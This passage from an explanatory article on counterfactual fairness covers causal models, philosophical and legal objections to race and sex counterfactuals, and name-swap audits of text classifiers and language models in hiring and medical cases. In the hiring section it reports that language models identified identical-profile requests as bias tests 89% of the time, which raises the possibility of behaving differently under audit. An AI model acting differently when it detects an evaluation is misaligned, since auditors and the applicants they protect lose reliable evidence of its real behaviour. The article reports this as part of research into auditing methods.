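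Under the postcode equation above, Dana's comparison with Ben fails the first condition whatever Ben's file contains, because her chance of approval depends on her group. If the first two conditions hold exactly, so does the third, since changing either person's attribute leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The third condition can add something only when counterfactual fairness holds approximately. Contrastive fairness mainly adds the requirement that the software's own scores support the difference between the two decisions.

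Chakraborti and colleagues also tested their method on the law school data. They list "accuracy" figures of 0.873, 0.894 and 0.918 for earlier methods and 0.937 for their own. The first three are the errors that Kusner and colleagues reported, so higher numbers are worse. If the fourth is also an error, the new method predicted first-year results less accurately than the earlier ones, and the experiment gives no evidence of an improvement.

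### One dataset, several counterparts

The non-white applicant's counterpart has grades of 3.82 and a test score of 47.64 only because the equations keep e₁ and e₂ the same when race changes. Silva shows that data can't establish that these terms would stay the same. Suppose each person has one set of background terms as a white applicant and another as a non-white applicant, both sets follow the same bell-shaped distribution, and their correlation is ρ. We can learn only one of the two sets from any person's file.

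If ρ is 1, the counterpart is the one already calculated. If ρ is 0.5, the best guess for each unseen term is half of the observed one. The applicant's expected counterpart then has grades of 3.52 and a test score of 42.72, for a weighted score of 19.20, which is far below the cutoff and slightly below the 19.36 he actually got. The expected score reaches the cutoff only if ρ is at least about 0.87. Every value of ρ fits the records equally well, because nobody has a test score from both worlds. Even an experiment that could assign race at random would not reveal ρ, since each participant would still produce only one score.

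Some conclusions hold despite this problem, and Dana's postcode is an example. If the equation for group 1 stays the same but people in group 0 live in postcode 1 when v is at least 0.9, the shares are still 90% and 10%. Dana's v is below 0.9, so in group 0 she would certainly live in postcode 0 and get the loan. The probability of this was 8/9 under the first equation, and it can't be lower under any other equation that reproduces the two shares, as long as v is independent of group.

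Lena also earns 32 and belongs to group 1, but she lives in postcode 0, so Rule 2 approves her. Her v is at least 0.9. Under the first equation, she would certainly live in postcode 0 in group 0 too, so Rule 2 treats her fairly. Under the second, she would certainly live in postcode 1 and be refused, so Rule 2 favours her because of her group. An auditor could report that Dana's chance of approval in group 0 is between 8/9 and 1, and that Lena's is between 0 and 1. Silva recommends more work on such ranges.

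Data can at least rule out some models. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, fitted additive equations of the same type to the law school data and compared the background terms across four groups defined by race and gender. If the model were right, the terms would have the same distribution in every group, and the chance of finding differences as large as theirs for test scores would be about 3 in 10¹⁸. The regression had removed the average effects of race and gender but left other differences between the groups. This weakens Álvarez and Ruggieri's law school counts, which rely on the same additive form.

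### Wrong arrows and uncertain graphs

An analyst can also get the causes wrong. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, give an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the choice of car. An analyst who wants to predict salary mistakenly concludes that the car influences salary and that race doesn't influence the car, and so treats the car as a safe feature.

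In their equations, belonging to the second racial group adds 1 to education, and this increase carries through to salary and car. Suppose a predictor weights education at 0.5, car at 0.5 and race at −0.5. Under the wrong graph, changing race changes the prediction by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the predictor looks fair. Under the true graph, the car changes too, and the prediction changes by 0.5.

A causal graph can also lack an arrow it should have. If the second group makes up only 10% of the data, a program that infers causes from data may fail to detect that race affects education, and the analyst would then use education freely.

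Ma and colleagues propose a method that learns to generate counterparts without a given causal graph. They accept that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without some causal model, so they replace the graph with more general assumptions. One is that the direct causes of salary relate to it in the same way in every racial group. This assumption fails when an employer pays one group less for the same education, which is a case the method should detect.

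Small errors in the estimated counterparts may cause little unfairness. Zhou and colleagues prove that if every estimated counterpart is within a distance ε of the true one, and the prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance, their averaging method leaves an average unfairness of at most Lε. For example, if only the test scores are wrong, by at most 2 points, and the prediction changes by at most 0.03 per point, the average unfairness is at most 0.06. But nobody can measure ε for real people, because their true counterparts are never observed. In the law school example, changing ρ from 1 to 0.5 moved the expected test score by almost 5 points.

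With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, so we may learn little from checking only one. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, therefore audit a classifier using many graphs. The user lists any known restrictions, such as that nothing else in the data causes race. A program repeatedly draws random samples from the data and searches for graphs that fit each sample and the user's restrictions. It then fits equations to every graph, generates counterparts and records how often the classifier's prediction changes.

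In a test on artificial data, the sensitive attribute was A and the classifier used two other features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows the share of a logistic regression's negative predictions that became positive when A changed from 0 to 1.

| What the user assumes | Average share that changed | 95% range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| X₁ and X₂ don't cause A | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
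| A doesn't directly cause X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| A doesn't directly cause X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

With no assumptions, the result is too uncertain to use. One reasonable assumption about the order of causes is enough to reveal a large effect. But if the user rules out the arrow from A to X₁, the estimated effect is close to zero and its range is narrow. The range covers only the graphs the user allows, so it can be narrow even when the user has wrongly excluded the true graph.

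On the COMPAS criminal records, Valério and colleagues assumed that race, age and sex come before criminal history and don't cause one another. They trained three classifiers without race, so all three would pass a flip test on it. Changing Black defendants' race to white in the causal models reversed between 28% and 39% of the predictions that they would reoffend, depending on the classifier. For each classifier, this share varied by at most about four percentage points across the causal graphs. This is good evidence that uncertainty about the graphs' arrows hardly matters here, provided the ordering is right. The method also assumes that no hidden variables affect the results, and this experiment used only linear equations.

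### Is it only equal approval rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" the same as demographic parity, the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group, and they offer a proof in each direction. If they are right, the counterfactual part of the definition, which is hard to check, may add nothing to an ordinary comparison of groups.

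They derive parity from counterfactual fairness by assuming that the background variables are independent of the sensitive attribute. If changing a person's attribute never changes the distribution of predictions for that person, the predictions depend only on the background variables. These variables have the same distribution in every group, so the predictions do too. Silva accepts this result for simple models. Under such a model, auditors can show that a predictor isn't counterfactually fair just by finding that its predictions are distributed differently across groups.

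The result fails when the attribute and a feature are related without one causing the other. Suppose Dana's group and postcode both depend on where her grandparents settled, and her group has no effect on her postcode. Changing her group would then leave her in postcode 1, and Rule 2 would be counterfactually fair to her, although it approves the two groups at very different rates. Many people would find that conclusion hard to accept. Kusner and colleagues suggest that in such cases the analyst should usually treat the earlier cause as a sensitive attribute too. Their example is a mother's race, which is a cause of her child's.

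In the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity. They define each person's background variable as that predictor's output, then build a new predictor that repeats it. Changing the attribute doesn't change this variable, so the new predictor meets the formal definition. By this argument, even the lender from the first section who ranks green applicants by savings and picks purple ones by lottery could pass.

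Silva objects that calling a number a background variable doesn't make it a cause of anything. A counterexample is a predictor that outputs the number of standard deviations by which a person's score exceeds their own group's average. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. For someone with a prediction of 1, the counterpart's prediction is exactly 1 if ρ is 1, but if ρ is 0.5, it is 0.5 on average and varies widely. The predictor satisfies parity either way but is counterfactually fair only when ρ is 1.

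The dispute is about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider a setting in which they can build a model of their choice, and they acknowledge earlier work showing that parity isn't enough once the model is fixed. An auditor would be unlikely to let the lender pick whichever model clears it, so Silva is right about any serious use of the test. Rosenblatt and Witter's own experiment supports this. Three of their methods gave predictions with almost the same distribution in all four groups, but one of the three ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men in a very different order from the other two, so parity did not determine which people got the high predictions.

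Where counterfactual fairness implies parity, it shares a well-known weakness of parity. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) describe two ways gender could affect admission to Berkeley, directly and through the applicant's choice of department. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if these variables share no hidden causes, a counterfactually fair process must admit men and women at equal rates. Berkeley would therefore fail the test even if every department treated men and women identically, because more women applied to competitive departments.

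Kusner and colleagues deal with this by letting the analyst declare some routes acceptable, much as Kilbertus and colleagues do with resolving variables. In the Berkeley example, the analyst changes the applicant's gender but keeps the department the applicant chose. Nothing else in that graph can then change, so the test becomes an ordinary flip test. Kusner and colleagues accept the choice of department because they think the applicant controls it, and a lender could try the same argument about Dana's postcode.

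## Does it make sense to ask what would have happened had a person been of another race or sex?

Every causal model of Dana's case includes a counterpart of her in group 0, and the models differ only in where that counterpart lives and how much the counterpart earns. If the groups are races or sexes, some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that there is any such counterpart.

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland raised an early version of this doubt. They held that a cause is something an experimenter could, at least in principle, apply to a person or withhold, such as a drug. On this view race is not a cause, because nobody can assign a new race to an adult applicant and leave the applicant's schooling, job and address as they were.

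Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks that this misses the deeper problem. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up, after which a shop gives him a free newspaper and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. The make-up gets around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. Her own objection would remain, and it runs roughly as follows:

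1. Racial categories consist of social relations and meanings that grew out of a long history, including slavery and segregation. Skin colour and names are only signs of them.
2. Race therefore shapes people's schooling, income and address, and also how others interpret those facts.
3. To isolate the effect of race, an investigator needs two cases that are identical except for race.
4. No such cases exist, because changing the race changes the other facts or what they mean.
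5. So discrimination is not the effect of race alone.

Suppose a researcher sends employers applications from a black applicant and a white applicant, both with a high school diploma. In most large American cities, schools in black and white neighbourhoods differ in average quality, so an employer may value the same diploma differently. The researcher could choose a well-known, mostly white school for the black applicant, but an employer might then suspect that affirmative action had helped. Adding a test score doesn't solve the problem, since scores also depend on schooling.

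Kohler-Hausmann still accepts such studies as evidence of discrimination. She finds them convincing because most people believe applicants with those credentials deserve the same response, not because the researchers have isolated race. She imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with the same CV, both wearing the same skirt. If employers prefer the woman, the applicant's sex has changed the outcome, but whether this is sex discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect men and women to wear.

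In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 95% chance if Harvard had treated him as African-American. People who accept that figure can still disagree about whether it shows discrimination.

These examples support her view of what discrimination is, but they don't count against testing for it. If an outcome can change with race without being wrongful, discrimination must involve more than a changed outcome. The change can still be good evidence of discrimination once people agree on which applicants deserve equal treatment.

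### What sex causes and what makes it up

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a related argument about causal diagrams, based on the difference between causing something and being part of it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock exists whether or not the window does. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule, and a molecule that loses one of its hydrogen atoms is no longer water.

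They first apply the distinction to religion. A diagram might have an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Such diagrams assume modularity, which means that an analyst can change one arrow and leave everything else as it was. The analyst could therefore send every Catholic to synagogue on Saturdays and still suppose that "Catholic" means what it means today. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd, because practices like Mass are part of what makes the religion what it is. Their argument about sex has the same form:

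1. A causal diagram treats sex as separate from its effects, so an analyst can change an effect and leave sex as it was.
2. Some of these supposed effects are part of what makes up sex as a social category. One example is that more men than women apply to study mathematics, which people regard as a male subject.
3. Changing such a pattern across society changes the category.
4. So the diagram can't isolate an effect of sex on its own.

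To show that sex is more than a bodily trait, they imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. Rejecting applicants for being women is that kind of wrong, because sex affects which careers people are steered towards and how others treat them. If earlobes affected people's lives in the same way, they would deserve the same protection.

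The example explains why sex discrimination is a special wrong, but it doesn't quite prove that the career patterns are part of what sex is. A thing can matter because of its effects, just as governments may fight a disease because of the poverty it causes without counting poverty as part of the disease. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to decide which features make up a category.

Their argument is stronger against some counterfactuals than others. They accept that individuals can depart from a pattern, as a Catholic who skips Mass does. Women do apply to mathematics departments, so an auditor can change the sex on one application without imagining a different society. The result shows how the department treats a woman who has chosen a subject associated with men. But to ask how women would fare if both sexes applied to mathematics at the same rate, we have to imagine a society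 in which the subject may no longer be associated with men, so we may learn little from the answer about discrimination in our own.

### Which race, and which possible world?

Kasirzadeh and Smart ask what would have to change for Nora, the rejected mortgage applicant, not to have been Latina. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. To judge a claim about Nora with a different race, we must first say what race is.
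2. If races are biological kinds, we can imagine changing hers, but this view is scientifically outdated.
3. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change.
4. If races are social constructs, the concept helps people to fight injustice, and we can't vary her race separately from that purpose.
5. So claims of this kind often have no acceptable interpretation.

The step about social constructs is the weakest. Citizenship is also a social construct, yet we can sensibly ask whether a bank would have lent to someone if she had been a citizen. Race usually affects more of a person's life than citizenship does, but that is Kohler-Hausmann's objection, and it doesn't follow merely from race being a social construct.

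Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that people can disagree about which imagined world is most like ours. Philosophers illustrate the difficulty with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust". It seems true, but a world destroyed by nuclear war is very unlike ours, so a world in which the button failed might count as more similar. Judea Pearl answers that people share a mental model of what causes what. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people in different social positions form different models.

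The law school example supports them on this point. In the same records, a rejected non-white applicant's white counterpart was either admitted or rejected, depending on an assumption that nobody could check. They advise modellers to state which view of race they adopt, whom they consulted about it, and whether their result would hold if the counterfactual were evaluated differently.

### Changing the name on an application

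In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin answered the statisticians' original worry by proposing to study the effect of perceived race. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes it is, without changing anything that happened before the employer saw the application.

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had already run an experiment of this kind, sending employers CVs with names that Americans associate with white or black people. The names changed how often employers called back.

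Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) explains why changing an applicant's name can test for racial discrimination. The experimenter changes a signal of race, such as a name, from one a black applicant would have to one a white applicant would have, then checks whether the employer's response changes. This works only if employers recognise the signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore surveyed people about the names and dropped some disproportionately African-American ones, such as Maurice and Jerome, that respondents didn't identify as African-American.

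The signal can be a person's appearance instead of a name. Weinberger cites a study that compared the racial make-up of drivers police stopped during the day and at night. If officers can't see a driver's race in the dark, a larger racial disparity in daytime stops suggests that race affects whom they stop.

Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. To learn whether authenticity affects the price, a dealer can list the same painting as an original or as a forgery and compare the offers, without having to turn a forgery into an original. The test is valid even though originals are worth more because of a social convention.

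The comparison also helps to answer Kasirzadeh and Smart, who reject the appeal to perceived race because people don't all perceive race in the same way. An experimenter needs only the employers in the study to recognise the signal.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which typically black names led people to form beliefs about income and criminal records as well as race. In another study, people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was black. An employer or a prosecutor who perceives race may therefore perceive much else differently.

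Suppose a researcher studies whether prosecutors charge black suspects more readily than white ones. If the researcher compares only suspects whom prosecutors believe to have the same criminal record, the study leaves out any effect of race on those beliefs. The researcher may think that suspects with equal records deserve equal treatment. That position is reasonable, but it is a moral one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to say what they think perceiving race involves and what they think just treatment would be. They don't conclude that such tests are impossible.

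Weinberger agrees that a counterfactual sometimes can't settle the matter, and discusses an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. If the employee had been a woman, she would have kept her job if married to a man but lost it if married to a woman.

A flip test on a computer file would have the same ambiguity, because the result would depend on how the file records the marriage. If it gives the spouse's sex, changing the employee's sex produces a woman with a husband, and the decision flips. If it has a yes-or-no entry for same-sex marriage, the same change produces a woman with a wife, and the decision stays the same. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and ruled that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination.

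### Changing a field in a computer file

When the decision-maker is a program, an auditor can avoid most of these difficulties. Rule 1 takes a number, 0 or 1, for the applicant's group. We can calculate the rule's output for Dana's file with a 0 in that field without saying what race is, who Dana would have been, or what a loan officer would infer from her name. Kohler-Hausmann's doubts about imagining another Dana, and Kasirzadeh and Smart's, don't affect this calculation, because it is only about the program.

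Some of the worry about meaning remains. A learned model might give ten years in the same job more weight for group 0 than for group 1. Changing the group field would then also change how much Dana's job history counts, much as race can change how an employer values a diploma. The flip is still a fact about the model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of group.

The flip also doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The college that adds 5 points to correct a distorted test fails the flip test, even though its correction treats equally able people alike. So Kohler-Hausmann's point that a changed outcome does not by itself amount to discrimination applies to programs as well as employers. Changing a field also can't remove the objections to counterfactual fairness, because that definition depends on how Dana's postcode and income would have differed.

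### Does an adjusted comparator answer the objection?

Álvarez and Ruggieri offer their adjusted comparator as a response to Kohler-Hausmann. They accept her complaint that comparing people with identical records ignores how race or sex shaped those records. In their tenure example, Clara, who has 12 papers, could therefore be compared with a man who has 18.

This answers the part of her objection about unequal lives but not the part about meaning, because a committee may also judge the same 18 papers differently if a woman wrote them. It is also more vulnerable than a flip test to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument about causal diagrams, because it requires estimating what Clara's record would be without the effects of her sex.

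Álvarez and Ruggieri reply that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative, and that claimants need evidence. Arguing about similarity one person at a time would also be too slow for large numbers of decisions. These are good practical reasons to keep using comparators, but they don't show that the counterfactuals are true.

Álvarez and Ruggieri also describe the adjusted comparator as a target for the equality a society wants. On that reading, the six extra papers are an allowance a university should make for motherhood, and nobody has to know how many papers Clara would have published as a man. The university and its critics could then openly debate the size of the allowance, using research on how parenthood affects academic work.

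### The comparator in court

Courts also use counterfactual comparisons. Judea Pearl cites the US case *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* to support his causal account of discrimination, as the online publication Phenomenal World (2019) notes. The court asked whether the employer would have treated an employee of another race the same way if nothing else had differed.

According to Álvarez and Ruggieri, European Union law also requires evidence that the claimant was treated less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, for which the closest US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact, respectively. Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with a comparison in which only the protected attribute changes, and disparate impact with unequal outcomes from a practice that looks neutral.

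| | Direct discrimination, or disparate treatment | Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the decision | The protected attribute | A seemingly neutral feature or practice that disadvantages a protected group |
| Possible justification | In the EU, none in principle | A legitimate aim and proportionate means in the EU; business necessity in the US |
| Dana's example | Rule 1 subtracts 4 for her group | Rule 2 subtracts 4 for her postcode |
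| Useful evidence | Her decision flips when only her group changes | Group 1 has a lower approval rate, even at the same income |

A claimant starts with *prima facie* evidence, which is enough for a judge to presume discrimination unless the defendant rebuts it. In the EU, the burden of proof then moves to the defendant. In US disparate-treatment cases that rely on indirect evidence, an employer usually only has to give a legitimate reason for its decision, and the employee must still prove that the real reason was discrimination. Álvarez and Ruggieri stress that testing tools provide only the initial evidence.

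They add that legal experts usually expect a pattern across several comparable people, because one difference between two people could be chance. A flip test on a program without randomness avoids this problem because it gives the same result every time. Dana's flip under Rule 1 is therefore strong initial evidence of direct discrimination.

A model that passes the test can still violate Rule 2 of indirect discrimination. Dana would need to show that the postcode penalty falls mainly on group 1, and the lender would then have to justify it. According to Álvarez and Ruggieri, some scholars would go further and say that a model discriminates directly if it can infer a protected attribute from other features. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question the traditional grounds for separating direct from indirect discrimination. If segregation is part of what makes a racial group what it is, a penalty for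 living in a segregated postcode is hard to separate from a penalty for race.

Finding a comparator can be very hard when people make the decisions. Kohler-Hausmann describes a New York case about federal agents recruiting people to rob drug dealers who didn't exist. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases was white. The judge refused even to order the government to disclose how it chose its targets, partly because the defendants couldn't point to a white person whom agents had left alone after that person told an informant about robbing drug dealers.

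An auditor with access to a program can create a comparator when no real one exists by changing one field in a person's record. But Kohler-Hausmann's criticism of the courts still applies. She argues that when a court decides which differences make two people too unlike to compare, it also decides which effects of race count as legitimate reasons for unequal treatment.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from lending rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

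The order did not repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so workers and tenants can still sue. But a federal agency is now much more likely to pursue a lender for using Rule 1, which a flip test can expose, than for using Rule 2, which passes the test.

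## How are flip tests run on text, images and language models?

An auditor can flip Dana's group because her file has a field for it. A forum comment, a covering letter or a photograph has no such field, so the auditor has to make the counterpart by rewriting the text or editing the picture. If the edit changes anything besides the group, that could also change the output.

### Swapping identity words

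Early tests used short texts. According to Balkır and colleagues, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built sets of near-identical texts in which words associated with one social group replace words associated with another. Prabhakaran and colleagues (2019) changed the names mentioned in a text to look for bias against particular names. Most such work deals with text about a group rather than text written by its members, because the writer's group is harder to identify.

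In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied software that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Their ordinary model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Models learn this difference because "gay" is common in comments that people have labelled toxic.

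Their requirement, counterfactual token fairness, is that a score should hardly change when one identity word replaces another. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Let f(x) be the score of comment x, and Φ(x) the set of versions with a different identity word. Then

gap(x) = average over x′ in Φ(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)|.

The same model scored the sentence at 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". For "Some people are gay", the average gap over "straight" and these three words is therefore (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94)/4 = 0.78.

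A swap should sometimes change the score, as when "That's so gay", a common insult, becomes "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and expect most of them to start from a toxic comment. They therefore focus on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. They also measure the gap only on comments of up to ten tokens, where a swap is more likely to make sense. Focusing on non-toxic comments doesn't exclude every asymmetric pair, since a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when "black" is replaced with "white".

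They tried three remedies. "Blindness" replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds swapped comments to the training data and keeps their original labels. Logit pairing adds a training penalty for any difference between the model's raw scores for a comment and its swapped version. The table gives average gaps for the 35 words used in training and for 12 others.

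| Model | Gap, training words | Gap, other words | Score for "gay" sentence | Score for "straight" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing (strongest) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The blind model passes the test perfectly on the training words, but only by rating both harmless sentences as probably toxic. Logit pairing gives much better scores, though neither remedy helps much with words it wasn't trained on. But among test comments with identity words, pairing misclassified 83 toxic ones that the ordinary model had classified correctly, and corrected only 20 that the ordinary model had got wrong. Of the 83, 27 had an asymmetric counterpart, so the identity word was part of what made them toxic.

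Replacing one word can also leave a text inconsistent, like the female "husband" in the census data. "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church" unless the program replaces "church" too. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity words.

### Separating the effect of a name from chance

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from huge amounts of it and are then trained to follow instructions. An auditor can give one a job application, ask for a yes or no, change the applicant's name and ask again. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), for example, replaces "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington".

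Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answer may change even if the name doesn't. Suppose a model approves an application with probability 0.9 whatever the name. Two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, which an auditor could mistake for an effect of the name. If the probability is 0.9 for one name and 0.8 for the other, the runs will disagree 26% of the time. Only the first name is approved in 18% of pairs, and only the second in 8%. The effect of the name is the difference between these two rates, 10 percentage points.

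Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so many audits report the difference in approval rates instead of the share of decisions that flip. An auditor can also repeat a request unchanged to measure how often the answer varies, which researchers call the noise floor. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of identical repeats, and in 17.9% when the question was about caution with controlled drugs. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero makes it pick the most likely next word each time, but in practice this doesn't remove all the variation.

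### Job applications

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the experiments in which researchers send employers matching CVs under different names. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively white or black, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screening. A second set of pairs compared men's and women's names. The table shows the gaps in the rate of "yes" answers for five of the models, in percentage points.

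| Model | White minus black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among Fortune 500 employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured black ones, although two of those nine results were weak. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train their models caused the reversal. The audit included only one model from 2023, so it can't show whether other models of that period favoured white names too.

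Flips in opposite directions also cancel out in these gaps. The largest gap in favour of black names was 3.01 points, for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. But this model gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The black name must have done better in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and the white name in roughly 1,460. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how many of these flips came from noise or from quirks of particular names.

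Tests that use short, artificial prompts may also miss bias that appears in practice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from the information technology sector and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, this instruction nearly eliminated the gaps in interview rates between groups. They then added details that a recruiter might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black and female candidates.

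In one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. With details about Meta, the gap was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It disappeared when these models had to write out their reasoning first, and returned when they were also limited to the top 10%. This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Deleting the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description made little difference, which suggests that they don't explain the direction of the gap.

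Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models from the inside. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists for text associated with each race, and used the difference between the averages, after rescaling, to find a direction u that represents race. For any list v, the program then moves the part that lies along u to a neutral midpoint b:

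v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u. They did the same for gender. On the openly available models they tested, this brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the CV had no name but listed membership of an alumni network at a historically black college, which is good evidence that the model had been responding to race in those cases.

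Newer models' answers may depend less on the name in the prompt, at least with plain prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave every profile 40 different names. The models rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, shortlisting rates differed by about 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

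The two hiring audits are compatible. Both tested Qwen3.5-397B, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured black names by 1.04 points. A gap of that size in one model would move a five-model average by only 0.2 points. Vohra and Ravikiran also used minimal prompts, so their result doesn't contradict what Karvonen and Marks found with prompts that included company details.

Vohra and Ravikiran mainly wanted to test a result from *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a set of requests for financial aid. Models in that benchmark favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minorities when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage. Black applicants' hiring ratings were about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, roughly half the advantage in the aid requests.

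A language model may also treat a test differently from a real application. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. When the profiles were identical except for the names, the models described the requests as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. They had ranked the candidates in these sets equally, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a racial preference. To disguise the test, the researchers varied the candidates' qualifications and balanced the names across many sets, and the models then mentioned fairness testing only 2% of the time. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average, which is at least comparable to any racial difference in the rankings.

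The wording of the job advertisement can also change which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download. Inclusive language led some of them to favour non-white candidates over white ones, while coded language about "cultural fit" led some to favour white candidates. An auditor who tests only one advertisement could therefore be wrong about which group a model favours when the wording is different.

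Employers may also use a model to summarise CVs before someone else decides. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million summaries by four models. The facts hardly changed with the candidate's name, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries. When another model made hiring decisions from these summaries, its decisions sometimes changed with the name, in either direction, which a comparison of average hiring rates could miss.

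### Medical cases

Doctors in the United States give less pain treatment to patients from racial minorities than to white patients, and a model trained on their writing might do the same. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using six short cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They presented each case with eight patient identities (four races for each of two sexes), given by a label or a name. They then compared the model's output for each identity with its output for a white man with the same case. Both runs used the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices as far as possible.

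None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of the two studies was significant after correction. For the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 comparisons showed that any difference in pain ratings was smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The choice of model mattered far more, with the same white male patient receiving the high opioid dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another.

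The evidence on opioids is weaker. The smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between patients. Young and Matthews cite a study of a real emergency department where 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A model could have reproduced that 11-point gap without the smaller study detecting it.

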